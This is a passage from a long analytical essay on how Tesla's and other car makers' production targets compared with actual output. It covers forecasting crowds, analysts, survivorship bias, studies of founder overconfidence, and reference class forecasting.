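The median ratio is 1.1. The Semi's ratio falls to 2.4 if the hand-built lorries of late 2022 count as the start, although only a few dozen were on the road two years later, according to Fortune (2025).

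### Other people's tallies

In August 2016 the Wall Street Journal reported that Tesla had missed more than 20 of Musk's projections in five years, ten of them by an average of nearly a year (Pulliam, Ramsey and Dugan, 2016, *Elon Musk Sets Ambitious Goals at Tesla*). Some of the projections were about output and others about finances. The article did not count the projections that came true, so a success rate can't be calculated from its figures.

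Four of these misses can be expressed as ratios of actual to target. Tesla reached 0.90 of its goal for Model S deliveries in 2014, 0.92 of its delivery forecast for 2015 and 0.85 of its forecast for the second quarter of 2016. It reached only 0.70 of the rate of 100,000 vehicles a year that Musk had predicted by the end of 2015. So even before the Model 3, Tesla came closer to its delivery totals than to the rate Musk had predicted.

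Later tallies cover more of Musk's forecasts, including those about self-driving cars and Mars. A New York Times analysis, reported by NDTV, examined 602 business goals from 15 years of posts and public comments. Musk met 19 per cent of them on time, and 35 per cent came late or not at all. The rest were impossible to verify or not yet due. *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, by Greenberg and M., includes only predictions whose deadline had passed and leaves out those that Musk could easily make come true himself. *Tracking Elon Musk Predictions* (2026), from the satirical website MuskOmeter, gives half credit for late results.

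| Tally | Forecasts with a known result | True on time |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times, from NDTV | About 325 | 35% |
| Greenberg and M., all subjects | 43 | 16% |
| Greenberg and M., Tesla and cars | 17 | 12% |
| MuskOmeter | 73 | 11% |

MuskOmeter publishes an accuracy score of 24 per cent, which is more than double its on-time rate because the score includes half credits. It also gives an average "Elon Time" multiplier of 2. It calculates this slip ratio from the 14 predictions that came true late and excludes the 46 that failed outright.

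Musk's record of meeting his goals may have worsened. According to NDTV, he completed nearly three quarters of the goals he set in 2015 but met fewer than half of his 2020 goals on schedule. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first counts goals completed and the second only those met on time, and the older goals have had longer to be completed. FlowingData (2026) summarised the same analysis as showing more promises each year but little change in the number achieved. Tesla's production forecasts do not fully fit this trend, since its worst misses on the Model 3 came before its accurate guidance for 2023.

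Greenberg and M. quote a 2024 tweet in which Musk said he generally aimed for the "50% percentile date", so that half his predictions would be late and half early. If each prediction about Tesla and cars had an independent 50 per cent chance of being on time, the probability of two or fewer successes in 17 would be about one in 850. The 15 production targets are weaker evidence against that claim, because five or fewer successes would happen by chance about 15 per cent of the time. The sizes of the errors are harder to explain by chance. Tesla fell at least 40 per cent short of five targets and, as far as its published figures show, beat none by more than 25 per cent.

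### How the scoring rules change the score

Hudson Labs marks a prediction as wrong if it did not come true by its deadline, whether it came true soon afterwards or never. For example, Musk's prediction that deliveries of the updated Model S would begin in May 2021 counts as wrong because they began on 10 June.

Leaving aside prices and self-driving, the list includes 13 forecasts from February 2019 to January 2022 with a definite result that concern vehicle volumes or the launch of a car or factory. Different rules, applied one at a time, give very different success rates:

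| Rule | True on time |
|---|---|
| Hudson Labs' own scores | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Shanghai counts as a miss, because it had built fewer than 1,000 cars | 2 of 13 (15%) |
| Repeated forecasts count once | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| 499,550 deliveries count as 500,000 | 4 of 13 (31%) |
| Launches get six months' grace | 7 of 13 (54%) |

The "500k" tweet of February 2019 and its correction account for three of the ten failures, because Hudson Labs scores the original figure, the corrected rate and the corrected delivery forecast separately. Two more concern the Berlin factory. Counting every repetition makes sense for judging how often Musk's statements mislead people, but less sense for judging how well Tesla plans, since one late factory can then count as several failures.

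Revised deadlines can make Tesla look more punctual. Tesla started building the Model 3 in July 2017, as officially scheduled, but Pulliam and colleagues report that it had originally planned to launch the car by the end of 2014, about two and a half years earlier. Even so, the 2017 start may have come earlier than Musk expected, since in 2016 he had doubted the official date.

Small differences in how a target is worded can change its score. Wieczner put Model 3 output in the third quarter of 2017 at 84 per cent below Musk's predictions, which fits the monthly figures in Musk's July tweet. Measured against the company's slightly lower forecast, the shortfall is 83 per cent. That difference hardly matters here, but for the 2020 deliveries a difference of one tenth of a per cent determines whether Tesla met its target.

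### Analysts and the Model 3 tracker

Wall Street analysts had doubts about the Model 3 schedule from the start. In July 2017 they pointed out that Tesla usually took three months to build as many cars as it hoped to make in December alone, according to Fortune (2017). An analyst at the investment bank Cowen questioned whether 30 cars built largely by hand were "mass production".

By the end of the year, analysts had cut their forecasts to a small fraction of Tesla's original plan, but most were still too high. *Why Tesla Model 3 Deliveries Missed the Mark* (Korosec, 2018) gives an average forecast of about 2,900 deliveries in the fourth quarter. Tesla delivered 1,550, about 53% of that forecast. Individual forecasts ranged from 800, by Colin Rusch of Oppenheimer, to about 5,800, by Evercore.

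Part of that error came from timing. Tesla built as many Model 3s after 9 December as in the roughly four months before, and 860 were still in transit when the quarter ended. It built 2,425 during the quarter, so the analysts' average forecast would have been only 20 per cent too high if it had been for production rather than deliveries.

In February 2018, Bloomberg launched a tracker that tried to measure output directly, using vehicle identification numbers (VINs), the unique codes that car makers give to each vehicle. For example, if cars finished on 1 June have serial numbers around 30,000 and those finished two weeks later have numbers around 34,000, the factory has used about 4,000 numbers and built at most about 2,000 cars a week. The true figure is lower if the factory skips some numbers, as Tesla did.

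Bloomberg combined two sets of vehicle identification numbers (VINs) to estimate Tesla's output. Tesla registered VINs in batches with the US safety regulator before building the cars, which gave a rough idea of how many it planned to make soon. Thousands of owners also sent in the VINs of cars they had received, which showed what Tesla had built some weeks earlier. Bloomberg found that the two sets worked well together but poorly alone.

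| Quarter | Model 3s built | Tracker's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2018 | 9,766 | 9,285 | −5% |
| Q2 2018 | 28,578 | 27,957 | −2% |
| Q3 2018 | 53,239 | 53,457 | +0.4% |
| Q4 2018 | 61,394 | 61,113 | −0.5% |
| Q1 2019 | 62,975 | 79,130 | +26% |

In each quarter of 2018, the tracker was closer to actual production than the analysts' average forecast. For the third quarter, analysts expected about 50,416 cars, which was 5 per cent too low, according to *Model 3 Tracker Nearly Nails Tesla's Latest Production Result* (Randall, 2018). Analysts at Bernstein and UBS were not independent of the tracker, since they had begun using it to advise clients.

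The tracker failed when Tesla started exporting the Model 3. Tesla used a separate sequence of VINs for each version of the drivetrain and always kept some in reserve. Bloomberg's *Model 3 Tracker Misses Tesla's Production Shortfall* explains that overseas cars needed new sequences, which doubled the number of unused VINs. Tesla registered more than 140,000 VINs in the first quarter of 2019 and built fewer than half that many Model 3s. Few Chinese owners could help correct the estimate, because China restricts access to Bloomberg's website. Bloomberg retired the tracker in May 2019.

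By the end of a quarter, the tracker's figures already included VINs from most of the cars it was counting, so it was mainly estimating what Tesla had just produced. Its good results therefore can't be fairly compared with a target announced five months ahead. The tracker was still useful in early 2018, when it showed Tesla falling well short of its guidance long before the official results came out.

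### Forecasting crowds

Good Judgment Open and Metaculus are websites that combine volunteers' probabilities or estimates for future events into a crowd forecast. Several of their questions were about Tesla's output.

The Good Judgment crowd did reasonably well in 2016. Tesla expected to deliver 80,000 to 90,000 cars that year, and *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* (Kapoor and MacDuffie, 2017) asked whether it would deliver more than 80,000. The crowd put the chance at 50 to 55 per cent until early July, then lowered it to between 15 and 25 per cent from August. Tesla delivered about 76,230.

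The crowd did much worse on the Model 3. In July 2017 the same project asked how many Model 3s Tesla would deliver before 1 July 2018. Nearly 90 per cent of the forecasts were split roughly equally between 50,000 to 100,000 and 100,000 to 200,000, according to Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde (2018), in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*. Tesla delivered 28,386. The question's background notes quoted Musk's figure of 100,000 to 200,000 for the second half of 2017, which may have raised the crowd's estimates, although it had not accepted his goals in full. In October the crowd learned that Tesla had built only a few hundred Model 3s, but at the end of the year it still gave the correct answer, under 50,000, only about a 50 per cent chance.

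In April 2018 the organisers added a question with narrower ranges. The crowd favoured 36,000 to 43,000 deliveries almost throughout, and was wrong again. Kapoor and colleagues blame its reliance on Bloomberg's tracker, which estimated production, while the question asked about deliveries. Tesla had built 41,029 Model 3s by the end of June 2018, so the crowd's range was correct for production.

Metaculus users were also too optimistic about the Model 3. *When will Tesla deliver the 115,000th Model 3?* (ryancasburn, 2017) collected forecasts until September 2017. The crowd predicted 2 July 2018, but Tesla reached the milestone on 1 December. Counted from the day the question closed, Tesla took 442 days instead of 290, a slip ratio of 1.5. Tesla's own target of 5,000 cars a week had a worse slip ratio of 2.2, though the two ratios concern different milestones.

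The users had much more information by the time *Model 3 spot production rate at end of 2018?* (jzima, 2018) closed to new forecasts in August 2018. They expected 6,517 cars a week at the end of the year, but the result was 4,611. They apparently assumed that the spring's rapid growth would continue, as Tesla had when it promised 6,000 a week by late August.

### Forecasts that were too low

Sceptics were right about most of the big targets, but few of them gave a numerical forecast that Tesla's output could exceed. In 2016 a UBS analyst called Tesla's production targets "ridiculously aggressive", as Pulliam and colleagues reported, and MIT Technology Review wrote that Tesla was bound to miss its goal of 500,000 cars in 2018. Predicting only that Tesla will miss is easy, since that would have been correct for ten of the 15 targets above.

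MIT Technology Review did include enough information for a proper forecast. It explained that a typical assembly line makes 100,000 to 150,000 cars a year after ordinary stoppages and shortages. One such line for Tesla's older models and one for the Model 3 would make 200,000 to 300,000 cars. Tesla built 254,530 in 2018. The close match is partly luck, because nobody knew in 2016 that Tesla would need a third line in a tent, but the estimate is based on what other factories achieve and doesn't use Musk's target at all.

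Some pessimists who gave figures were too pessimistic. Rusch's forecast of 800 deliveries in late 2017 was about half the result, and the other analysts' average for the third quarter of 2018 was slightly low. Metaculus users also underestimated deliveries in both 2020 and 2021. MetaculusOutlooks (2020) recorded a crowd forecast of 491,000 for 2020, made after Tesla had reported its first three quarters. That was 2 per cent too low for the year, but nearly 5 per cent too low for the fourth quarter, the only one left to predict. *How many electric vehicles will Tesla produce (units delivered) in 2021?* (MetaculusOutlooks, 2020) recorded a forecast of 899,000 for 2021, which was 4 per cent too low.

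Pessimistic forecasts can also be right for poor reasons. The Good Judgment crowd correctly predicted that Tesla would not announce a Chinese factory before 1 July 2018. Many forecasters argued that expanding into China would be unwise, and probably infeasible, while Tesla was struggling in California, but Tesla announced the Shanghai factory on 10 July.

Supporters made larger errors than any of these. In 2018 CleanTechnica published a calculation by Alex Voigt, a Tesla investor, that the company would make 3 million cars in 2021 if growth continued at its recent pace. Tesla made 930,422 that year.

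### Would a simple discount have done better?

Anyone can forecast output by lowering a company's targets by a fixed percentage. For a fair comparison with other forecasters, the percentage should be based on information available at the time. The four ratios from the Wall Street Journal's examples have a median of about 0.88, which suggests a 12 per cent reduction. Those examples were all misses, so this reduction is probably larger than Tesla's record justified in 2016.

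Cutting each target by 12 per cent brings it closer to the result in eight of the 15 cases, hardly better than chance. The worst targets improve only slightly. For example, the target of 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017 becomes 4,400, against actual output of 793. Halving every target improves accuracy for four of the seven new-vehicle targets and for Berlin, but reduces it for all the others.

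We can compare the same discount with outsiders' forecasts. Tesla's figure in the first row is a rough total that assumes the company followed its 2017 schedule and then made 5,000 cars a week for six months.

| Outside forecast | Forecast | Result | Tesla's own figure | Tesla's figure less 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment crowd, July 2017: Model 3 deliveries by June 2018 | Mostly 50,000 to 200,000 | 28,386 | 175,000 | 154,000 |
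| Metaculus users, August 2018: Model 3s a week at the end of 2018 | 6,517 | 4,611 | 6,000 | 5,280 |
| Analysts: Model 3s built in Q3 2018 | 50,416 | 53,239 | At least 50,000 | 44,000 |
| Metaculus users, late 2020: deliveries in 2020 | 491,000 | 499,550 | Over 500,000 | 440,000 |
| Metaculus users, May 2021: deliveries in 2021 | 899,000 | 936,222 | Over 749,000 | 659,000 |
| Metaculus users, 2025: cars built in 2025 | 2.16 million | 1.65 million | 2.15 million (deliveries) | 1.89 million |

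Applying the discount gives a more accurate forecast than either Tesla's or the crowd's in the second and last rows, and a less accurate one than both in the three rows between them. Assuming no growth would have been even more accurate in August 2018 and in 2025, but far off in 2021, when deliveries nearly doubled.

Metaculus' 2025 forecast is the most surprising, because it stayed high after deliveries fell in 2024 and production was weak in early 2025. *How many vehicles will Tesla report producing in 2025?* (2021) still showed 2.16 million before Tesla reported its third quarter, almost exactly the low end of Musk's guess from the previous October. The Good Judgment crowd did better on deliveries by the end of the year. The final forecast on Good Judgment Open's *How many total vehicles will Tesla deliver in 2025?* was a 60 per cent chance of fewer than 1,640,000, and Tesla delivered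 1,636,129.

A forecast can also be much too high if it discounts Tesla's target growth rate instead of its target total. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, the user who created the question *How many vehicles will Tesla produce in 2026?* noted Tesla's target of 50 per cent annual growth, allowed for an "undershoot" to between 30 and 40 per cent, and arrived at 4 to 5.5 million cars in 2026. Tesla built 1.76 million in the twelve months to September 2026. The market's estimate in late 2025 was far closer, at 1.9 million, although only a handful of people had traded on it.

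## How other car makers' production promises turned out

Tesla's misses look ordinary beside those of other companies. Five new American electric vehicle makers reached a median of 36 per cent of their first large volume target. Ford, General Motors and Volkswagen, all run by hired managers rather than founders, sold fewer than half the electric cars their long-range goals called for. The newness of the vehicle and its production process explains these results better than whether a founder was in charge. A company's youth also matters, mainly because a young company can run out of money before it has fixed the problems in its factory.

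The table uses the low end of any range. It counts vehicles built if the target was for production, and vehicles sold or delivered otherwise.

| Company | Chief executive | Stated | Target | Result | Attainment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New makers of electric vehicles** | | | | | |
| Rivian | Founder | March 2022 | 25,000 built in 2022 | 24,337 | 0.97 |
| Rivian | Founder | February 2020 | 250,000 a year by 2025 | About 42,000 | 0.17 |
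| Lucid | Hired | 2021 | 20,000 in 2022 | 7,180 built | 0.36 |
| Fisker | Founder | 2022 | 42,400 built in 2023 | About 10,200 | 0.24 |
| Nikola | Hired (founder left in 2020) | Early 2022 | 300 to 500 lorries delivered in 2022 | 131 | 0.44 |
| Lordstown | Founder until June 2021 | 2020 | About 2,200 pickups in 2021 | None | 0 |
| **Founder-led companies with an established business** | | | | | |
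| Xiaomi | Founder | May 2024 | At least 100,000 delivered in 2024 | Over 135,000 | 1.35 |
| BYD | Founder | Early 2023 | At least 3 million sold in 2023 | 3.02 million | 1.01 |
| BYD | Founder | March 2025 | 5.5 million sold in 2025 | 4.6 million | 0.84 |
| **Established car makers** | | | | | |
| General Motors | Hired | January 2024 | 200,000 to 300,000 electric vehicles built in 2024 | About 189,000 | 0.95 |
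| General Motors | Hired | 2022 | Capacity for a million electric vehicles a year in North America by the end of 2025 | About 170,000 sold in the United States in 2025 | 0.17 |
| Ford | Hired | 2021 | 600,000 electric vehicles a year by the end of 2023 | About 116,000 in 2023 | 0.19 |
| Volkswagen | Hired | 2016 | 2 to 3 million electric cars sold in 2025 | About 983,000 | 0.49 |

Peter Rawlinson, Lucid's chief executive in 2022, joined the company six years after others founded it, although people often describe Lucid as founder-led. BYD's totals include plug-in hybrids. General Motors' goal of one million was for capacity, so its ratio shows only how far sales fell below planned capacity.

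### Rivian and Lucid in 2022

Rivian, which makes electric pickups, SUVs and delivery vans in Normal, Illinois, built 1,015 vehicles in 2021. In March 2022, it told investors in its *Q4 2021 Shareholder Letter* (2022) that its equipment could make enough vehicles to deliver over 50,000 that year, but that it expected to have parts for only 25,000, the number it gave as guidance. Tesla's weekly Model 3 targets had been more like Rivian's higher number, in that they were rates the production lines should reach if nothing else limited output.

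Rivian built 2,553 vehicles in the first quarter of 2022 and kept its guidance at 25,000 for the year (Rivian, 2022). That was still demanding, since it meant averaging about 7,500 in each remaining quarter. Rivian built 10,020 in the fourth quarter (Rivian, 2023) and ended the year 663 short. WGLT's *Rivian narrowly misses 25,000 production target for 2022* (2023) reported that a further 714 vehicles had left the assembly line but still needed parts, software checks or wheel alignment. Counting them would have put Rivian 51 over its target.

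Rivian's high score of 0.97 is partly due to the date of the forecast. By then, more than two months of 2022 had passed, and the company had already lowered expectations. Autoblog (2022) quoted Garrett Nelson, an analyst at CFRA Research, calling the guidance "well short" of what Rivian had said in its roadshow, the presentations a company gives to investors before it sells them shares. The score would be lower if measured against the earlier plans, which Rivian presented before a share sale that raised $13.7 billion.

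Rivian did much worse against its older goal. In early 2020 its founder, RJ Scaringe, said the company would be making 250,000 vehicles a year by 2025, according to The Driven's *Rivian aims to introduce three more models by 2024* (2020). The goal depended on three cheaper models, none of which was on sale by the end of 2025.

Lucid, which makes luxury electric cars, shows how much lowering a target can improve a company's ratio of output to target. It began deliveries in late 2021 with a target of 500 for the year and delivered 125 (WhichCar, 2022). At the end of February 2022, it cut that year's production forecast from 20,000 to between 12,000 and 14,000 (Mihalascu, 2022). In August it cut the forecast again, to between 6,000 and 7,000. It built 7,180 cars that year, which is 0.36 of the original target, 0.60 of the low end of the first revision and 1.20 of the low end of the second.

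Lucid was not certain to meet its August forecast, though. It had built only 1,405 cars in the first half of the year, according to InsideEVs' *Lucid Cuts 2022 Production Forecast Once Again To 6,000-7,000 EVs* (2022), so it had to more than triple its output in the second half to reach 6,000, and it quadrupled it. Lucid could forecast a steep increase in production reasonably well a few months ahead, much as Tesla could in August 2018, but not a year ahead. In 2025 it was still building fewer than 20,000 cars.

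### Production problems and demand problems

Prices and stocks of unsold cars showed when Tesla began to run short of buyers, and they also help to distinguish production problems from weak demand at other companies. By this test, Rivian's shortfall in 2022 was a production problem. That March it had about 83,000 preorders for its consumer vehicles, more than three times what it built that year, and it had just tried to raise prices for existing customers before backing down. Preorders alone are weak evidence because customers could cancel for a full refund. But the vehicles Rivian had built and not yet delivered at the end of the year equaled only about five weeks of output. Rivian's chief executive, RJ Scaringe, blamed the supply of parts, according to Supply Chain Dive.

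Lucid is harder to classify. It had more than 37,000 reservations in August 2022, and Engadget's *Lucid Motors has drastically reduced its production target, again* (2022) reports that Rawlinson blamed "extraordinary supply chain and logistics challenges". That explanation is convincing for the first half of 2022. But by the end of 2023, Lucid had built about 5,200 more cars in two years than it had delivered, and it had cut prices. Evidently, many of the reservations never became sales.

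Fisker missed its forecast even though Magna, an experienced contract manufacturer, built its cars in Austria. Parts were late at first. Then Fisker delivered fewer than half of the roughly 10,200 cars that Magna built in 2023, partly because it had not organised a way to sell and deliver them.

By the summer of 2023, Ford was missing its target mainly because demand was weak. It postponed its goal of 600,000 electric vehicles a year and cut the price of its electric pickup by up to about $10,000. Volkswagen reduced output at one of its German electric-car plants the same summer because orders were weak. BYD fell short of its target in 2025 after its sales growth in China stalled.

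General Motors had trouble first with production and then with demand. In July 2023 it told investors that automated equipment for assembling battery modules was holding up its electric vehicles, and that it was adding manual lines in the meantime. The problem closely resembled Tesla's in 2017, which was well known by then, and it arose even though General Motors had been building cars for more than a century. A year later the module problem had eased, but Mary Barra, the chief executive, gave up on having capacity for a million electric vehicles in 2025 because the market was growing too slowly.

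### Survivorship

Tesla is studied so much because it survived the Model 3 ramp, when, Musk later said, it came within about a month of bankruptcy. If it had failed in 2018, few people would now be comparing its output with its targets for 2019 to 2023, which are the ones it came closest to meeting. Its median attainment ratio of 0.94 is therefore the record of a company that survived its worst ramp.

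A hypothetical group of ten start-ups shows what this does to a forecast. Each promises 10,000 cars in its first full year. Four run out of money and build none, while the other six build 7,000 each. Someone who studies the survivors will conclude that start-ups reach 70 per cent of their targets, and will expect 7,000 cars from the next one. The average over all ten is 4,200. In symbols,

expected output = p × s × target,

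where p is the chance that the company gets into production at all and s is the average attainment ratio of those that do. Data from survivors can supply s but say nothing about p. The average also hides something, because none of the ten companies builds anything close to 4,200 cars.

Lordstown went bankrupt in 2023, Fisker in 2024 and Nikola in 2025. Three failures out of five would be a poor estimate of the failure rate, because well-known collapses come to mind most easily. Famous companies can be picked to support either side. For example, *Til Death Do Us Part* (2022) lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Facebook as successes under founders, and WeWork and Theranos as failures under them.

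Four of these five companies, Lucid, Fisker, Nikola and Lordstown, reached the stock market by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a listed company that has cash but no business and exists to merge with a private one. Lawyers generally thought the legal safe harbor for forecasts covered these mergers, whereas the law excludes initial public offerings. Companies that merged with a SPAC could therefore publish projections covering several years, which provide a better sample. Rivian, which held an initial public offering, had less freedom to publish such projections.

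In *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections*, Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues (2022) collected data on every SPAC merger over twenty years. Four fifths came with at least one financial projection, and the average projection looked nearly four years ahead. Companies had met 35 per cent of the revenue forecasts that were old enough to check. The online appendix gives 42 per cent for 102 forecasts one year ahead and 21 per cent for 39 forecasts two years ahead. Tesla met a similar share of its volume targets (five of 15, or 33 per cent), although predicting revenue is different from predicting vehicle counts.

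The projections were also far above what similar companies had achieved. SPAC companies forecast average revenue growth of 116 per cent a year, while companies that had recently gone public through ordinary IPOs had grown by 41 per cent. Over three years, growth of 116 per cent multiplies revenue by about ten, and growth of 41 per cent by less than three. In the year after their mergers, only 38 per cent of the SPAC companies gave any guidance, and that guidance covered about seven months.

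Investors had encouraged high forecasts. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Should SPAC Forecasts be Sacked?* (2021) describes a separate study in which share prices at first rose more when forecast growth was higher. Small investors traded more in response to such forecasts, but institutions did not. In January 2024 the SEC increased companies' legal exposure for these projections, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers* (2026). The poor record of the new vehicle makers in the table partly reflects the SPAC route to market, which rewarded high forecasts regardless of who ran the company.

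### Do founders exaggerate more than hired managers?

Research on this question conflicts. Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, studied large American companies in the S&P 1500 share index from 2008 to 2012. Founder CEOs used fewer negative words than professional CEOs on Twitter and in calls with investors. They also held on to share options in a way that suggested they thought their companies were undervalued, and were more likely to issue earnings forecasts that turned out too high. Investors did not seem to allow for this.

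Annual reports show a similar difference. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Through the eyes of the founder*, Hendricks, Lang and Merkley counted positive and negative words in 11,285 reports from 2,061 companies. Founders led the company in about 30 per cent of cases, and their reports were more positive. Shares in the founder-led companies with the most positive reports later did worse, so investors had apparently taken the tone too seriously. However, the word counts measure only tone, and a cheerful report can still contain an accurate forecast.

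Collewaert, Vanacker and colleagues (2021), in *The sandwich game*, found the opposite in the study closest to a test of forecasting itself. They obtained 320 forecasts of the coming year's revenue that 82 companies had given privately to a European venture-capital investor, and compared each with the result. Their measure of bias was

bias = (forecast − actual) / (forecast + actual),

which is zero for a perfect forecast and cannot exceed 1, so a company that sells almost nothing does not swamp the average. About 68 per cent of the forecasts were too high. After adjusting for age, size, industry and other differences, the average bias was 0.07 for founders and 0.12 for hired chief executives. Those figures mean that founders forecast about 15 per cent more revenue than they achieved, and hired managers about 27 per cent more. As attainment ratios they are roughly 0.87 and 0.79. A second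 sample of 51 companies, with a different investor in another country, gave the same direction.

Collewaert and colleagues attribute the difference to what founders stand to lose. A founder expects to deal with the same investor for years, while a hired manager may want to make a good impression and move on. Investors gave companies with inflated forecasts a worse risk rating, and the researchers found no sign that inflating them helped a company raise more money.

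The studies may disagree because the forecasts had different audiences. A venture-capital investor receives a forecast in private, sees the result a year later and remembers who made it. A chief executive on Twitter speaks to millions of people, some of whom will buy shares, reserve a car or apply for a job before the result is known. Musk's targets were public, so Lee and colleagues' evidence probably applies better to him. But their sample consists of companies that had grown large with the founder still in charge, so it leaves out founders whose optimism ruined the business.

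Musk would be hard to classify in either study. Collewaert and colleagues identified founders partly from company deeds, but Musk's title of co-founder is based on a legal settlement.

Overconfidence is also common among hired managers, who can fall for the planning fallacy as easily as anyone else. *CEO Overconfidence and Management Forecasting* (2016) covered 3,300 chief executives and classed between 36 and 51 per cent of them as overconfident in any given year, according to a University of Iowa summary. The more confident ones issued more earnings forecasts and were more often wrong. Lack of skill may be part of the reason. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) compared the usual measures with detailed personality assessments and found that executives who scored as overconfident also tended to have lower general ability. This was true of measures based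 on share options and on earnings guidance, both of which Lee and colleagues used.

### What new technology did to process plants

The best evidence on newness comes from another industry and does not concern founders. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a report by the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Energy, used confidential data from 34 companies, including Exxon, Dow and DuPont. It covered 44 chemical, oil and mineral plants in North America, most of which used some technology for the first time, and had output figures for 43 of them.

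Planners usually assumed that a plant would produce 85 to 95 per cent of its design capacity once production had stabilised. Merrow and colleagues measured average output in the second six months of operation and found that it was 72 per cent of design capacity. Just over half of the plants produced less than 85 per cent, and almost a quarter produced half or less.

To measure newness, they divided each plant into steps, such as a reactor or a separation unit, and counted those using technology that no company had yet used commercially. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94 per cent of capacity. The 34 with at least one averaged 66 per cent. A regression, which estimates the separate effect of each factor, gave

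performance = 85.8 − 9.7N + 0.33B − 4.1W − 17.9S.

Here performance is a percentage of design capacity and N is the number of new steps. B is the percentage of the plant's heat and material flows that engineers knew from earlier plants instead of calculating from theory. W rates from 0 to 5 the trouble with waste during development, and S is 1 if the plant handled mainly solids and 0 otherwise. Two otherwise identical plants, one with three new steps and one with none, would differ in performance by 29 percentage points. The formula accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation between plants, but it was tested on the same plants it was fitted to and would do less well on others.

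The number of new steps predicted trouble better than their share of all steps or their share of the cost. Merrow and colleagues explain that the units in a plant were linked, so one failed unit can stop the whole plant, and a cheap new step is as dangerous as an expensive one. Tesla's robotic lifters are a good example, as they served a process worth about 3 per cent of the car's cost. Plant size made no difference, and neither did complexity once the researchers had allowed for new technology.

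They also checked whether the technology was new to the company, even if others had used it. Plants using technology new to the company also did worse, but the correlation was about half as strong (−0.34, against −0.67 for the number of new steps), and including this factor did not improve the final formula. All of this could be known early, often before detailed engineering began.

Unlike a chemical plant, a car plant can keep a buffer of half-finished vehicles between steps. RAND also measured performance from each plant's start-up, so a plant that opened two years late could still score well. Tesla's ratios include such delays, which is one reason its median of 0.47 for new vehicles is lower than the 66 per cent for plants with new technology.

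### The founder, the product or the firm

The evidence most strongly supports newness as the explanation for missed targets. Tesla's median ratio of output to target was 1.01 for company totals, which rested mostly on cars it already made, and 0.47 for new vehicles. Musk was chief executive throughout, so any effect of his temperament was present in both. The plants RAND studied belonged mostly to large, experienced companies, and the more that was new about a plant, the further it fell short.

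Xiaomi, a phone maker that had never built a car, looks like an exception because it beat its first target by more than a third. But the work that was new to Xiaomi was mostly familiar to the industry. Xiaomi bought its battery cells from established makers and had access to China's network of electric-car suppliers. It also announced the target in May 2024, after it had finished the factory, begun deliveries and taken tens of thousands of orders. Its first year is consistent with RAND's results, which suggest that a company's own inexperience matters less than unproven technology.

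The evidence that car makers miss targets because founders run them is weak. Lucid and Nikola missed badly under hired chief executives, while BYD and Xiaomi met targets under founders. Rivian, a start-up run by its founder, and General Motors, an old company run by a career manager, had similar results. They reached 0.97 and 0.95 of a target for the current year, and each reached 0.17 of a goal set several years ahead. Two companies are too few to show much, and long-range goals tend to depend on models that do not exist yet, so it is hard to separate the effect of a distant deadline from that of a new model.

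How a car maker fared after missing a target depended most on its age. Ford reached about a fifth of its electric-vehicle target for 2023 and lost $4.7 billion on electric vehicles that year, but sales of petrol vehicles and vans covered the loss. Fisker, a young company, came slightly closer to its own 2023 target but was bankrupt by June 2024.

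## How to turn a founder's production claim into a forecast

A forecaster can turn a production claim into a forecast by replacing its single number and date with ranges taken from similar past claims, then adjusting those ranges as evidence arrives. This method gives a central estimate of 22,000 Cybertrucks for 2024 when it uses only information available at the end of 2022. Tesla built about 39,000. For the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat driverless taxi, the method gives about 20,000 in 2027, within a range of 4,000 to 100,000.

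### The outside view

Planners usually estimate from the details of their own project, such as its tasks, staff and likely problems. To counter the planning fallacy, Kahneman and Tversky advised them in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979) to look first at how a set of similar projects had turned out. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo called the first approach the inside view and the second the outside view.

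Their example was a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months, but the team took eight years. A few minutes after they made their estimates, Kahneman asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years, but he had not used this knowledge in his own estimate.

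The 1979 method keeps part of the inside view. It starts from the average of the class and moves towards the planner's estimate only as far as such estimates have been informative in the past:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (planner's estimate − class average),

where r is the correlation between earlier estimates and results. Suppose new vehicles have taken 1.8 times as long as promised on average, a company insists on its date (a ratio of 1.0), and r is 0.3. The corrected ratio is 1.8 + 0.3 × (1.0 − 1.8), or about 1.56, so a promised year becomes almost 19 months.

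Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, developed the idea into reference class forecasting, a procedure for public works. A planner lists the cost overruns of comparable finished projects and uses them to work out how much to add to the new budget for a chosen chance of staying within it. In 2004 Flyvbjerg helped write guidance on the method for Britain's Department for Transport. He calculated from 46 rail projects that planners should add 40 per cent to a rail budget for an even chance of staying within it, and 57 per cent for a four in five chance.

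Planners first used the method on a tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had budgeted £320 million, including a 25 per cent allowance for surprises, and replacing that with the 57 per cent allowance raised the budget to about £400 million. The line that opened in 2014 cost £776 million. Inflation and changes to the route account for part of the difference, but even the corrected budget was probably far too low. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) found more encouraging results across a broader set of real projects, where reference classes predicted both cost and duration better than the usual alternatives.

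Every project belongs to many reference classes, and the choice of class can determine the forecast. The Cybertruck, for example, was a Tesla, a pickup and a vehicle with an unproven body. A forecaster can try two or three classes and treat any disagreement between the results as part of the uncertainty. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) also objected that much of the overrun in Flyvbjerg's data arose because projects grew after their first budgets. Tesla's slip ratios have the same problem, because they depend on which announcement is used as the starting point.

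A small set of past cases understates the range of possible results. If a new case is equally likely to rank anywhere among n earlier ones, it has a 2/(n + 1) chance of falling outside their range. With seven past cases, that chance is one in four, so the lowest and highest past results are not safe limits for a forecast.

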